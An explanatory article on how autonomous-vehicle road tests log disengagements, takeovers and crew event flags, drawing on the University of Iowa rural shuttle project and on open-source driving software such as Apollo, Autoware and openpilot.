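# Recording Disengagements and Safety-Driver Event Flags in Autonomous Vehicle Road Tests

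## Road testing with a safety driver

An autonomous vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that can do all of the driving within set conditions. Developers normally test these vehicles on public roads with a safety driver before sending them out with nobody at the wheel. The safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat, supervises the system and takes over when needed. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a developer of ordinary cars to complete 50,000 automated miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one. The requirement for heavy trucks is 500,000 miles.

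During road tests with a safety driver, the vehicle logs each change from automated to manual driving, and the crew may add marks and comments. Developers use this record to find and fix faults, and some regulators have used it to monitor developers.

### What the system does

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The central term is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other people on the road. Trip planning, such as entering a destination, is not part of it.

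The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the developer designed the system to work in, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. It can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

SAE defines the fallback as the response when a vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD or has a system failure, a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Sometimes a human continues the drive. Otherwise the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights on would qualify, as would stopping in the lane in some circumstances.

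Who performs the fallback is the main thing that separates the levels:

- At Level 3 the ADS drives within its ODD but relies on a person for the fallback. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready.
- At Level 4 the ADS performs the fallback itself and can reach a minimal risk condition with no human help. It still has a limited ODD.
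- Level 5 removes the ODD limit. The system can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

Levels 1 and 2 cover driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control. The human is still driving at these levels, and the system is not an ADS.

In a finished Level 4 vehicle, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger who is allowed to sleep, but during a test of the same system, a safety driver supervises every mile. SAE International still considers the system under test Level 4, because the level reflects what the developer designed the system to do, and no set of tests can confirm a level. A safety driver who takes over early prevents whatever the ADS would have done next, including its own fallback, so it is often impossible to tell from the log of a takeover whether the vehicle would have brought itself to a safe stop.

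### A test drive

ADS for Rural America, a University of Iowa project, is a good example because the university published both its crew rules and its results. The project ran a Ford Transit shuttle bus around a 47-mile loop of highways, small towns and gravel roads. *Safety Management Plan* (Carney, Roe and Ahmad, 2021) describes who does what on board. Carney's *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* covers the last 20 drives, in April and May 2023.

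The safety driver watches the road and the vehicle at all times, with hands on or near the wheel. Under the plan, the driver is to disengage the ADS "at the first moment deemed appropriate", for instance when the vehicle is about to break a traffic rule. A small screen to the left of the wheel shows the current mode, the route, the speed limit and a few other items. The driver does not need to touch it while the bus is moving.

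The co-pilot sits in the other front seat and is described by Iowa Engineer (2023), the engineering college's magazine, as a second set of eyes. The co-pilot gets far more information than the safety driver, on a screen that shows the state of the sensors and software, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and its planned path. The co-pilot tells the safety driver what the system is about to do and which objects it has failed to detect, starts and stops the recording, flags moments in the data, and takes notes for later review. The work is split so that neither person has too much to do, since having to type notes would make the safety driver worse at the job.

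When members of the public are aboard, a researcher looks after them. A remote monitor watches live video of the surroundings, can call for help in an emergency, and notes anything that should be reviewed later.

Before each trip, the crew checks the sensors and tests manual takeover. With electronic control of the bus switched on, they turn the wheel, press the brake and press the accelerator, confirming each time that the bus returns to manual mode. They then drive a short lap near the laboratory, partly to check that the recorder works. The plan allows one drive a day to limit fatigue.

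The safety driver drives the bus by hand before starting the automation. The bus must be in the center of its lane and below the speed limit stored in its map, and the driver must not be steering, braking, accelerating or shifting. The driver must also judge that automation is safe, given the traffic, the weather and how well the system is working that day. The driver then presses the "Engage" button on the steering wheel.

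The safety driver can end automated driving by pressing a button on the steering wheel, which is the preferred method, or by turning the wheel, pressing either pedal, or hitting an emergency stop button. Turning the wheel takes firm pressure, and it may seem to resist for a moment. The electronic control system also returns control of the bus to the driver automatically when it detects certain faults. After a fault, the automation stays off until the fault has cleared and both crew members agree that it is safe to continue.

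A takeover is voluntary if the human chose it and forced if the system gave up or failed. Carney and colleagues use "voluntary takeover" only for pressing the button, and call the use of pedals, wheel or emergency stop a "safety takeover". Later results from the same project count all of these as "voluntary". The wider sense is more useful because a person decided to act in each case, but anyone comparing two sets of figures has to check which sense applies.

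A takeover can be classed as "voluntary" even when the system is not working properly. On a night drive in May 2023, the bus's satellite positioning degraded. The bus drifted right, crossed the lane line and ran onto the rumble strips, and the safety driver switched the automation off twice to steer back to the center. The software had not switched itself off, and Carney counts no forced takeovers in all 20 drives.

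### Four counts that are easy to confuse

A disengagement is any change from automated to manual mode, whoever or whatever started it. A takeover is a human assuming control. A reportable disengagement is one that a particular law requires the developer to report. An event flag is a timestamped mark that a person adds to the log to record a notable event, with or without a change of mode.

In a hypothetical test drive, local law requires a report only if the system fails or the safety driver has to act to keep the drive safe.

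| What happens | Disengagement | Takeover | Reportable | Event flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery van blocks the lane. The ADS waits behind it, and the safety driver switches to manual and steers around. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The ADS starts a left turn in front of an oncoming car. The safety driver brakes. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The ADS passes a horse-drawn buggy without trouble. | no | no | no | yes |
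| A cyclist wobbles near the curb. The ADS slows down and gives room. | no | no | no | yes |
| A sensor fails. The ADS alerts the crew and hands over, and the safety driver drives on. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The ADS parks at the depot. The crew switches it off, with no driving left to do. | yes | no | no | no |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **2** | **5** |

The one drive has produced four different totals, all correct, and each can change without the others. If the legislature rewrites the law, only the third changes. If a co-pilot doesn't flag buggies because they seem uninteresting, the fourth is lower even though the vehicle drove the same way.

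The Iowa results show the same gaps on a real road. The co-pilots flagged 259 voluntary takeovers over the 20 drives. The data also include 277 flags for encounters with "vulnerable road users", the project's term for a group that included pedestrians, cyclists, buggies and farm equipment. The bus was already in manual mode for 24 of those encounters, so these flags cannot mark disengagements.

The 259 takeovers probably don't include every disengagement either. At two of the stops, the safety driver would shift into park, which switched the automation off, then load the next leg of the route and switch the automation back on. The bus parked itself successfully at those stops 31 times. None of the 25 reasons in Carney's list of takeovers matches this routine, and "other" covers only 13 cases. The vehicle's log of mode changes should therefore be longer than the co-pilots' list.

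### Why anyone keeps these records

Crashes are the most important outcome, but a test program sees very few of them. The bus had no crashes in the 20 Iowa drives, which total about 960 miles. The project also recorded no safety-critical events, its term for incidents with abrupt braking or acceleration or a large swerve. From these results alone, a developer would learn almost nothing about where the bus performs poorly, and a fleet has to drive a very long way before anyone can conclude much from its crash count.

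The takeovers occurred about once every 3.7 miles, and their causes show particular weaknesses that engineers can work on. In 52 cases, the safety driver stepped in because traffic was approaching while the bus was trying to complete a turn. Another 32 involved lane changes, and the route required 80 lane changes in all. A further 27 involved a vehicle parked in the lane. The bus could edge past an obstacle but could not leave its lane to go around one.

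A takeover may also have prevented a crash. On some of the Iowa drives, the bus misread a traffic signal, in some cases starting to move on red, and the safety driver had to take over at once. It is unknown whether a collision would have followed, since cross traffic might have braked or there might have been none. Still, a vehicle with nobody aboard would have been in danger at these moments, and a crash count does not include them.

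Many takeovers are less serious, such as those for a blocked lane. Thirteen times, the bus stopped in the middle of an intersection during a turn and the safety driver finished the turn by hand. Carney thinks the bus might have completed the turn if given enough time, but the crew considered the wait unsafe. The total of 259 takeovers does not separate these cases from the red-light ones.

Each disengagement record describes the system and the human together, which complicates every use of the logs. At one stop sign on the Iowa route, the bus had to turn left onto a highway where traffic moves at 55 miles per hour. It completed the turn under automation on 10 of the 20 drives. One reason it didn't complete more was that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, did not always detect oncoming vehicles early enough for the bus to turn safely. But the safety driver decided when to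 take over, based on the gap in traffic and how hesitantly the bus was moving. Carney attributes many of the disengagements at turns to the safety driver's discomfort with the bus pulling out in front of fast traffic. With the same software, a bolder driver would probably have recorded more completed turns, and might have recorded a collision.

The number of takeovers depends on the safety driver's instructions as well as temperament. In the same vehicle on the same road, a crew told to disengage at the first appropriate moment will log more takeovers than a crew told to wait and see. The safety driver also decides when it is safe to switch the automation on, which affects the exposure, the amount of automated driving over which takeovers are counted. Human judgment therefore affects both the numerator and the denominator of a rate of takeovers per mile.

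In Iowa, three safety drivers shared the 20 drives, all on the same route, and takeovers averaged 13.0 per drive with a standard deviation of 3.8. The traffic, light, weather and safety driver varied between drives, and engineers changed the software at least once during the testing. Twenty drives are far too few to determine how much each factor contributed to the variation in takeovers. Miles without a takeover are also hard to interpret, because the system may have driven well or the safety driver may have missed a mistake.

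## How the vehicle detects and records a takeover

A safety driver who brakes hard can take control of the vehicle within a fraction of a second, but the takeover appears in the log only after several steps. A sensor measures the pedal. A controller compares the reading with a threshold and, if the reading is high enough, cuts off the software's commands and changes the mode. A program then broadcasts the new mode, and a recorder saves it.

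Commercial fleet operators keep most of this software private, but a few open projects document theirs. Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu started, and Autoware are both complete driving systems. The Iowa bus ran Apollo 5.5. openpilot, from comma.ai, is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS, but its code sorts takeovers into finer categories than the other two do.

### When an input becomes an override

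An override is an input from the driver that takes precedence over the software's commands. A button or emergency stop is the easiest kind to detect because it has only two positions. A button press also leaves little doubt about the driver's intent. Carney's maps of the Iowa drives show manual stretches in green where the driver pressed the button and in orange where the driver steered, braked or accelerated.

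Takeovers through the wheel or pedals are harder to detect because the sensors there give a continuous reading, so the system needs a threshold. A steering torque sensor picks up potholes and resting hands as well as deliberate turns. The threshold has to be high enough that a bump in the road doesn't cause an unintended disengagement, but low enough that the driver can take over in an emergency without straining against the wheel.

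Engineers can also require the reading to stay high for a minimum time. Suppose a vehicle needs at least 3 newton-meters of torque for 50 milliseconds. A pothole that jerks the wheel with 5 newton-meters for 20 milliseconds would not trigger a takeover, but a driver who pulls with 4 newton-meters for a third of a second would. The requirement delays the takeover by 50 milliseconds, during which a vehicle moving at 60 miles per hour travels more than four feet.

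A reading that hovers around a single threshold would switch the override on and off many times.Vehicles can prevent this by using a higher threshold for switching on and a lower one for switching off. Dataspeed, which sells kits that let software operate a car's pedals and steering, uses this method for brake lights in driver code on the Robot Operating System (ROS) documentation site. On cars with older firmware, the lights come on when the brake command passes 22% of its range and go off only when it falls below 20%.

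Developers also choose which inputs count as a takeover. In NVIDIA's VehicleIO software, any combination of throttle, steering, brake and gear can serve as an override. In Dataspeed's code, using either pedal, the steering wheel or the gear shifter switches the whole system off. openpilot switches off when the driver brakes or presses the cancel button. comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* gives the underlying principle that the driver must always be able to retake control immediately. But if the driver presses the accelerator, openpilot by default records an override of speed control and stays engaged. Turning the wheel similarly overrides steering. A tap on the accelerator is therefore a disengagement in a vehicle running Dataspeed's code but not in one running openpilot with default settings, even if both were driving equally well.

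Some vehicles do not report overrides. For these, the specification for Autoware's */vehicle/status/control_mode*, the message that carries the mode, describes a workaround in which the interface software compares what it commanded with what the vehicle did. If the command was to go straight and the wheels are turning left, a human is probably steering. This method can delay detection, and the software could mistake a failing steering motor for a human override because both produce a mismatch.

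The same driving software can behave differently in different vehicles. According to Apollo's guide to adding a vehicle, engineers should write a new vehicle controller for each one. A team that moves its software from a sedan to a van should check whether the override thresholds have changed before comparing the two vehicles' takeover counts.

### How the controller changes the mode

Dataspeed's code, for example, stores one flag for whether the system is enabled and separate flags for overrides of the brake, throttle, steering and gear. Any override normally clears the enabled flag. The code then publishes the new status and writes a line to a text log.

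The line gives a reason for the change, with varying precision. Overrides of the wheel and the shifter each have their own wording, as does the cancel button. The brake and the accelerator share one line, "Driver override on brake/throttle pedal", so nobody can tell from that line whether the driver was slowing down or speeding up. Faults in the brakes, throttle or steering appear as errors, a more serious category than the warnings used for overrides. When another program asks for the shutdown, the line reads only "DBW system disabled", with no reason. (DBW stands for drive-by-wire.)

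The code writes a "disabled" line only if the system flag has changed. If a driver brakes and a steering fault arrives 20 milliseconds later, the system is already off, so the code writes no "disabled" line for the fault. Anyone who searches only for these lines will find the driver's override but miss the fault.

The brakes, throttle and steering each stop following the software if no command arrives for 100 milliseconds. The code logs this timeout but does not clear the system flag. If the driver presses the brake during the timeout, the code does not count the press as an override, and the flag can still show "enabled" while the driver is slowing the car. A watchdog, a timer that detects when the software has stopped sending messages, can then shut the whole system down, alert the driver and apply the brakes.

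Releasing the pedal after a normal override does not restart automation. The driver or the software has to enable the system again, and NVIDIA's software also requires a command to clear the override first. This is safer, and it also simplifies the log, because three quick taps on the brake produce one disengagement instead of three.

A developer can change this behavior. The changelog for Dataspeed's current driver, in ROS Index's *ds_dbw_can*, lists new options in September 2026 to keep the system enabled after faults and overrides. The settings file appears to leave the usual shutdown on by default. A developer who turned it off for overrides could no longer find every takeover by searching for changes in the system flag.

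Software can also request a mode change, but the vehicle may reject the request. Autoware's documentation lists a hardware fault, an emergency stop and a large jump in commands as reasons for rejection. On some vehicles, only a physical switch can change the mode, so every software request fails. Analysts should therefore count changes in the vehicle's reported mode rather than software requests.

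### The mode signal

Apollo reports the mode in a field named `driving_mode`, Autoware uses a control mode message, and openpilot uses events for a similar purpose.

| Who is driving | Apollo | Autoware | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software steers and controls speed | `COMPLETE_AUTO_DRIVE` | `AUTONOMOUS` | engaged |
| Software steers, human controls speed | `AUTO_STEER_ONLY` | `AUTONOMOUS_STEER_ONLY` | engaged, with `gasPressedOverride` |
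| Human steers, software controls speed | `AUTO_SPEED_ONLY` | `AUTONOMOUS_VELOCITY_ONLY` | engaged, with `steerOverride` |
| Human does both | `COMPLETE_MANUAL` | `MANUAL` | disengaged |

Apollo also has an `EMERGENCY_MODE`. Autoware has three further values, `DISENGAGED`, `NO_COMMAND` and `NOT_READY`, and its design does not define which commands a vehicle accepts in any of them. No code in Autoware 2.0.0 that reads the message treats these values as automated driving. A search for `MANUAL` alone could miss a change from `AUTONOMOUS` to `DISENGAGED`.

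None of these mode names gives the cause of a mode change. Apollo's message makes the cause easier to look for because it also has fields for the brake, steering torque, gear and an error code under the same header. Autoware's control mode is in a separate message, so an analyst has to match it with the driver's inputs by time. The older Autoware.Auto design used its mode states to separate intentional manual driving from two unintended kinds, one where the conditions for automation were not met and one where the driving software had failed.

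openpilot comes closest to naming the initiator. Its events include a "user disable", for example after the brake pedal, and an "immediate disable" for serious faults such as a loss of steering. A "soft disable" gives the driver a little time to take over. Even these categories leave room for argument. Opening the door or unlatching the seatbelt triggers a soft disable, although a comment in the code describes the condition as user-triggered. Moving the shifter out of drive can also cause a soft disable in openpilot, while Dataspeed's code treats the shifter as a driver override.

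How precisely a takeover can be timed depends on how often the vehicle reports its mode. Autoware's specification lists a rate of 10 messages a second. Each timestamp records when the message was sent, not when the mode last changed, so the change happened at some point between the last automated message and the first manual one. That leaves an uncertainty of about a tenth of a second, plus any delay in detection. A small experimental vehicle that NEWSLAB NTU documents sends its mode only once a second. At 55 miles per hour, a car travels about 80 feet in one second.

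### Finding disengagements in the log

An analyst can find disengagements with a short program. The pseudocode below uses only two modes, AUTO and MANUAL. It treats very short manual periods as noise and merges takeovers that occur close together. The three time limits are examples and do not come from any standard.

```
FLICKER  = 0.3   # seconds: ignore shorter manual periods
MERGE    = 5.0   # seconds: join periods with less automation between them
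LOOKBACK = 1.0   # seconds: how far back to search for a cause

periods = each stretch of MANUAL that comes directly after AUTO
remove periods shorter than FLICKER
remove periods that begin with the vehicle parked at the end of its route

events = empty list
for p in periods, in time order:
    if events is not empty and p.start - events.last.end < MERGE:
        events.last.end = p.end
    else:
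        add p to events

for e in events:
    human  = any driver input in the LOOKBACK before e.start
    system = any fault or handover request in the same time
    if human and system:  e.initiator = "unclear"
    else if human:        e.initiator = "human"
    else if system:       e.initiator = "system"
    else:                 e.initiator = "unknown"
```

The program removes planned ends before it merges anything. If it merged first, it could combine a real takeover with a planned stop just before it and then remove both.

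Here is an invented log. It shows only the rows where something changes, and the vehicle sends its mode ten times a second.

| Time (s) | Mode | Input or fault | Parked at end of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | AUTO | none | no |
| 41.2 | MANUAL | none | no |
| 41.3 | AUTO | none | no |
| 87.6 | AUTO | brake pressed | no |
| 87.8 | MANUAL | brake pressed | no |
| 95.0 | AUTO | none | no |
| 97.5 | AUTO | wheel turned | no |
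| 97.7 | MANUAL | wheel turned | no |
| 110.0 | AUTO | none | no |
| 204.1 | AUTO | steering fault | no |
| 204.2 | MANUAL | steering fault | no |
| 230.0 | AUTO | none | no |
| 309.9 | AUTO | button pressed | yes |
| 310.0 | MANUAL | button pressed | yes |
| 330.0 | MANUAL | recording ends | yes |

The mode changes from AUTO to MANUAL five times. The program discards the change at 41.2 seconds because the manual period lasted only a tenth of a second. It discards the one at 310.0 because the vehicle had parked at the end of its route. The takeover at 97.7 came 2.7 seconds after automation resumed, so the program joins it to the one before. Two events remain:

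- From 87.8 to 110.0 seconds, with a human initiator. The driver pressed the brake 0.2 seconds before the change.
- From 204.2 to 230.0 seconds, with the system as initiator. A steering fault came 0.1 seconds before the change.

With a merge limit of two seconds, the same log has three events, or four if the analyst also keeps the flicker. Each setting suits some purposes. When the Iowa bus drifted onto the rumble strips, the safety driver switched the automation off twice to steer it back. An engineer trying to fix the drift would treat this as one problem, but someone studying the driver's workload would count both actions. Reports should therefore list the settings used to calculate a disengagement total.

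The filter for planned ends can also remove useful records. On six of the 20 Iowa drives, the bus hit the curb while parking at a community center. If a vehicle hits a curb at its last stop and the crew then switches it off as usual, the program discards the only mode change near the impact.

### Where the method fails

The program's first weakness is that it misses a takeover when the driver initially takes over only part of the driving. Suppose the driver turns the wheel at 150.0 seconds, which changes the mode from AUTO to SPEED_ONLY, and brakes at 156.0 seconds, which changes it to MANUAL. The program finds nothing because the manual period follows SPEED_ONLY, not AUTO. If SPEED_ONLY counted as automated, the program would find the brake press but miss the turn of the wheel, so the event would start six seconds late. It is better to record every departure from full automation and mark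 the partial ones separately.

Existing tools handle partial takeovers differently. The part of Autoware that manages mode changes treats the steer-only and speed-only modes as automated control. In black-box mode, NVIDIA's *TextUI Recording Tool* saves the surrounding data when either steering or speed control is lost. The only modes Autoware requires vehicles to support are `MANUAL` and `AUTONOMOUS`, so on some vehicles a partial takeover has to appear as one or the other.

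Attribution is difficult when the system and the driver act at almost the same moment. If the driver in the invented log had also pressed the brake at 204.15 seconds, just after the steering fault, the program would label the event "unclear", which is the right answer from this log alone. The order of the two timestamps doesn't establish the cause, because the gap between them is shorter than the time between two mode messages and they may come from different clocks. A twentieth of a second is also too short for a person to notice a warning and react, so the driver had probably begun to move before the fault, perhaps because the vehicle was already behaving oddly.

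Delays can cause a more misleading error, in which the program labels a forced takeover as voluntary. If the software disengages without sending a fault message, the driver may grab the wheel before the mode message updates. The program then finds a human input followed by a change to manual. A hand resting on the wheel can cause the same error. These errors make the system look more reliable than it was, so an analyst should check a sample of the "human" events against video or the crew's notes.

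If the software crashes, the log may not show a change of mode. Autoware's interface stops publishing the mode if it loses its connection to the vehicle, and reports an error elsewhere, so the last row in the mode log is still `AUTONOMOUS` even if the safety driver is steering by then. Restarting does not add the missing change, because Autoware's transition manager assumes `NO_COMMAND` until it receives its first message, and a switch from `NO_COMMAND` to manual does not count as a change from automated driving. Since February 2026, Dataspeed's driver software has restarted automatically after a crash, which makes the gap in the log shorter and easier to overlook.

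On one drive in the Iowa project, the Apollo recording stopped after about 12 minutes. The team discovered this while copying the data and never found the cause. The published results still include mileage for the whole drive, so another record must have covered the rest. The Apollo recording alone would have shown no disengagements for the remaining miles.

A program can catch such gaps by checking how often messages arrive. openpilot raises an alert if one of its services sends nothing for ten times its normal interval. If the vehicle reports its mode ten times a second, the same rule would mark the mode as unknown after one second without a message, and the analyst could exclude the affected miles from the exposure. But the rule works only if the vehicle sends its mode at regular intervals. Autoware's stated intention is to publish the mode only when it changes, although known vehicle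 interfaces do not yet do so. Under that design, long gaps between messages are normal, so the log needs a separate regular signal to show that the software is still running.

The search can miss remote driving even when every message arrives. Autoware's *Manual control* describes an interface for remote operators, who help when automated driving runs into problems, and local operators, who might use a joystick in a vehicle without a driver's seat. Their commands pass through Autoware, so the vehicle is still accepting commands from software, and its control mode can remain `AUTONOMOUS` while a person drives.

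These takeovers appear in a different signal, Autoware's operation mode, whose values include "remote" and "local", so an analyst needs both signals. Autoware also publishes a flag that is true while the operation mode is changing, and the operator who requested the change is responsible for safety until the flag clears. A request that fails to complete is an attempted takeover, and the program should store it separately from completed takeovers.

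## How drivers and co-pilots flag events and answer surveys

A vehicle's log can show that a person took over, but it rarely shows why, and it may show nothing when the vehicle does something odd and nobody intervenes. Crews flag events to supply this missing information, and some projects also survey the people on board, who may notice discomfort that no sensor measures. The Iowa project used both flags and surveys between 2021 and 2023.

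### What a flag adds to the log

A flag can give the reason for a takeover. In summer 2022 the Iowa bus could not turn right on a red light. The safety driver often waited for green, but sometimes took over and made the turn manually if there was traffic behind. At other lights the safety driver took over because the bus responded wrongly, for example by starting to move on red. A log of mode changes would show both kinds of takeover in much the same way, as a slow vehicle switching to manual at a traffic light. The co-pilots had recorded the reasons, so Carney's *Phase 3 (Urban Driving) Evaluation Report* could list five takeovers for turning right on red and ten for inappropriate responses at lights.

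Flags can also mark events without a takeover. In May 2023, dust from a tractor drifted across the road, and Carney describes the bus steering and braking slightly in response. Two weeks later, a turkey ran across the gravel road ahead, and the bus did not seem to react. An engineer who searched the log only for takeovers and hard braking would probably miss both events.

A human observer is especially useful when a sensor fails without an alert. Carney's *Phase 2 (Two Lane Undivided Highway and On- and Off-ramps) Evaluation Report* describes a February drive on which freezing rain coated the roof lidar. A wedge of the lidar's view straight ahead went almost blank, and the software treated it as empty road. Through the windshield, the crew could see oncoming vehicles that did not appear on the co-pilot's screen, and searching the software's list of detected objects would not have found them.

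Discomfort is another gap. Riders on the urban drives remarked that the bus accelerated hard between traffic lights and then braked hard for the next one. The team later reduced the maximum throttle from 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1. *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report* (Carney, 2024) found the ride much smoother.

### Ways to enter a flag

A crew member can flag an event or answer a survey by pressing a button, choosing from a menu, speaking or typing. Faster methods record less detail, and the methods differ in how much attention they require.

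| Method | Speed | Detail | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | one press | only the time | least, if the button is easy to reach |
| Menu | a few seconds | one of a fixed set of categories | eyes on a screen |
| Voice note | as long as it takes to speak | as much as the speaker gives | eyes and hands mostly free |
| Free text | slowest | as much as the writer gives, and easy to search | eyes and hands both busy |

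A safety driver working alone could reasonably use only a button or a voice note while driving, and even those take some attention from the road. With a co-pilot aboard, the choice depends more on what the engineers need. A button gives the most accurate timing, which matters because at 55 miles per hour, a flag five seconds late marks a point about 400 feet past the event.

When the automation disengaged, the Iowa co-pilots flagged the data on the display and then recorded the reason by voice. This marks the time of the event immediately and lets the co-pilot explain it at a calmer moment, but someone has to listen to the recordings later and sort them. Riders in the bus could presumably hear the explanations, which might have affected their survey answers.

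Spoken reasons also let researchers add categories as new problems arise. Carney (2024), in *Phase 1 (Controlled-Access Divided Highway/Interstate) Evaluation Report*, sorted the first 137 voluntary takeovers under 16 reasons. By January 2023, the list had grown to 29 in Carney's *Phase 5 (Connected Vehicles) Evaluation Report*. One new reason was trouble with the cellular connection. The bus was exchanging data with a car standing in for a stopped school bus, and when the link dropped, the bus stayed stopped even after the car had driven away. A menu written in 2021 could only have recorded this as "other".

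Takeover counts are harder to compare over time when the list of categories keeps changing. In Phase 2, Carney put 46 takeovers under right and left turns. From Phase 3 on, the list had separate entries for turns with traffic approaching and turns on which the bus stopped in the middle of the intersection, so readers can't tell from the published totals whether either problem became more common between the two phases. The Phase 2 list also has one entry for steering corrections due to wind and another for winds that pushed the bus over a lane boundary, with two takeovers in each. A developer can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the original voice notes and sorting them again when the categories change.

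### The Iowa drives

The US Department of Transportation funded the project, which cost $7 million, according to the University of Iowa's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America*. The project's loop had four stops, in Iowa City, Hills, Riverside and Kalona. Roe notes in *ADS Demonstration Grantee* that each drive could carry up to two members of the public.

The bus went around the whole loop in every phase, and the safety driver drove by hand wherever the automation could not cope. Each phase added something:

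- Phase 1 (October and November 2021) covered a divided highway. The software limited the bus to 50 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 65, so the safety driver kept the hazard lights on.
- Phase 2 (February and March 2022) added two-lane highways and ramps.
- Phase 3 (June and July 2022) added towns and traffic signals.
- Phase 4 (October 2022) added gravel and roads without lane markings.
- Phase 5 (January 2023) added messages from the simulated school bus.
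- Phase 6 (April and May 2023) added parking.

The team started 86 drives. Six had missing data, so the team excluded them from its official total of 80 but still used the data they did have. The table covers all 86 drives, and its last column gives automated miles per voluntary takeover.

| Phase | Drives started | Automated miles | Voluntary takeovers | Forced takeovers | Miles per voluntary takeover |
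|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 330 | 137 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 18 | 492 | 171 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 696 | 283 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 470 | 180 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 472 | 187 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 950 | 259 | 0 | 3.7 |
| **Total** | **86** | **3,410** | **1,217** | **14** | **2.8** |

The share of miles driven under automation rose from 58% in Phase 1 to about 99% in Phase 6, but the distance between takeovers hardly changed until the end. The team kept testing the bus on harder roads as it improved.

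Some of the improvement is visible in the reasons for takeovers but not in the rate. In Phase 1 the most common reason, with 31 takeovers, was that the bus did not slow down for a lower speed limit. The team corrected the map in several places, and the number fell to 15 in Phase 2, even though there were more drives. By Phase 3 this reason was no longer on the list.

The reasons for the takeovers also help explain why the distance between them jumped in Phase 6. In Phases 4 and 5 the bus could not park itself, so the crew took over at almost every stop. The safety driver also took over at railroad crossings, 19 times in Phase 4 and 21 times in Phase 5. By Phase 6 the bus could often park itself and handle railroad crossings, where the crew flagged only one takeover. On the rest of the route it needed help about as often as before. Without the parking and railroad takeovers, the distance between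 takeovers is 3.8 miles in Phase 4, 3.7 in Phase 5 and 4.0 in Phase 6.

Even that comparison is not quite fair to Phase 5. On one night drive, the bus stopped recognizing traffic lights. The crew kept going, and the safety driver took over 20 times, once at each intersection with lights. Carney traces all 20 takeovers to a full disk on one of the computers. If an analyst counts them as one fault, Phase 5 does better than Phase 6.

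Turns across fast traffic did not improve. The crew took over 18 times in the ten drives of Phase 4 because approaching vehicles made a turn unsafe. They did so 27 times in the ten drives of Phase 5 and 52 times in the 20 drives of Phase 6, so the rate per drive went from 1.8 to 2.7 to 2.6. The turns were the same in all three phases, but the traffic varied.

### A closer look at Phase 6

Intersections and traffic signals accounted for 37% of the 259 voluntary takeovers in Phase 6. Carney's smaller categories include 16 takeovers for vulnerable road users, 15 for abrupt braking with no known reason, nine for oversteering in a turn and nine for abrupt braking when another vehicle cut in. The crew also took over six times because of dangerous driving by others, such as a truck drifting over the center line.

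A takeover count can leave out failures, as the parking results show. The bus parked successfully in 54 of 80 attempts, which leaves 26 failures, but the list of takeovers has only 20 under "To park". The other six failures match the six times the bus hit the curb in Hills. The safety driver may not have taken over then because the bus had already stopped in its space. The list has no entry for curb strikes, so someone who read only the takeovers would not know about them.

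Flagging encounters that don't lead to a takeover also records how often the bus managed on its own, which a count of failures leaves out. The co-pilots flagged 122 encounters with pedestrians, 41 of them in parking lots or near the parking spaces. The safety driver felt the need to disengage in 11 of those 41, and the bus got through the other 30 without a takeover. Co-pilots also flagged encounters during manual driving so that researchers could compare how a person and the software handled them.

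### Forced takeovers and safety-critical events

The line between voluntary and forced takeovers is not always clear. In the only forced takeover in Phase 1, the system switched itself off because the safety driver was pressing the accelerator while trying to switch the automation on.

The most alarming case came on the last drive of Phase 2, when the bus's satellite positioning unit restarted and the automation stopped working without any alert. The safety driver found out when the bus failed to follow a curve and began to leave the road. The driver was still able to re-engage the automation by pressing the button, although it could no longer plan a path. The team then added a warning sound and a flashing indicator.

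In Phase 5 the bus also sounded a warning if data from its positioning or perception software was more than 1.5 seconds late. This happened four times, and each time the safety driver took over before the bus drifted or slowed. Carney counts these takeovers as forced. However, the list of that phase's 187 voluntary takeovers includes four under "Automation failed for unknown reason". These may well be the same four events, in which case the two totals overlap.

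The project also counted six safety-critical events, one in each of the first two phases and two each in Phases 4 and 5. In the clearest example, from January 2023, the bus was traveling at 50 miles per hour toward a truck stopped at a red light and failed to slow down. A collision warning sounded, and the safety driver braked hard.

Other cases depended on the crew's judgment. In Phase 4, the bus braked behind a line of vehicles at a red light. Carney lists this event because the safety driver and co-pilot felt the braking was abrupt enough to qualify. Another crew might not have counted it, because the project's definition sets no numerical threshold for abrupt braking.

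The definition also misses gradual dangers, such as a slow drift that can put a vehicle in a ditch without any abrupt movement. The Phase 6 count of zero leaves out the night the bus drifted onto the rumble strips. A developer could set a fixed threshold for braking and steering, have the software mark every event above it, and let the crew add others under a separate label. The automatic count would then be comparable between crews, and the crew's additions would include cases like the drift.

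### What riders said

The project recruited 166 riders who were either over 65, or over 25 with a mobility or visual impairment. Each rider filled in a survey before and after the ride. The percentages below are the shares of riders who somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement about "highly automated vehicles", before and then after the ride. Anxiety is the average of ratings from 0 to 10 during the ride.

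| Phase | Riders | "I can trust" them | They are reliable | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 48% → 78% | 61% → 87% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 32 | 41% → 62% | 44% → 66% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 32 | 60% → 75% | 63% → 81% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 60% → 75% | 55% → 75% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 19 | 42% → 68% | 58% → 89% | 0.4 |
| 6 | 39 | 64% → 64% | 64% → 85% | 0.8 |

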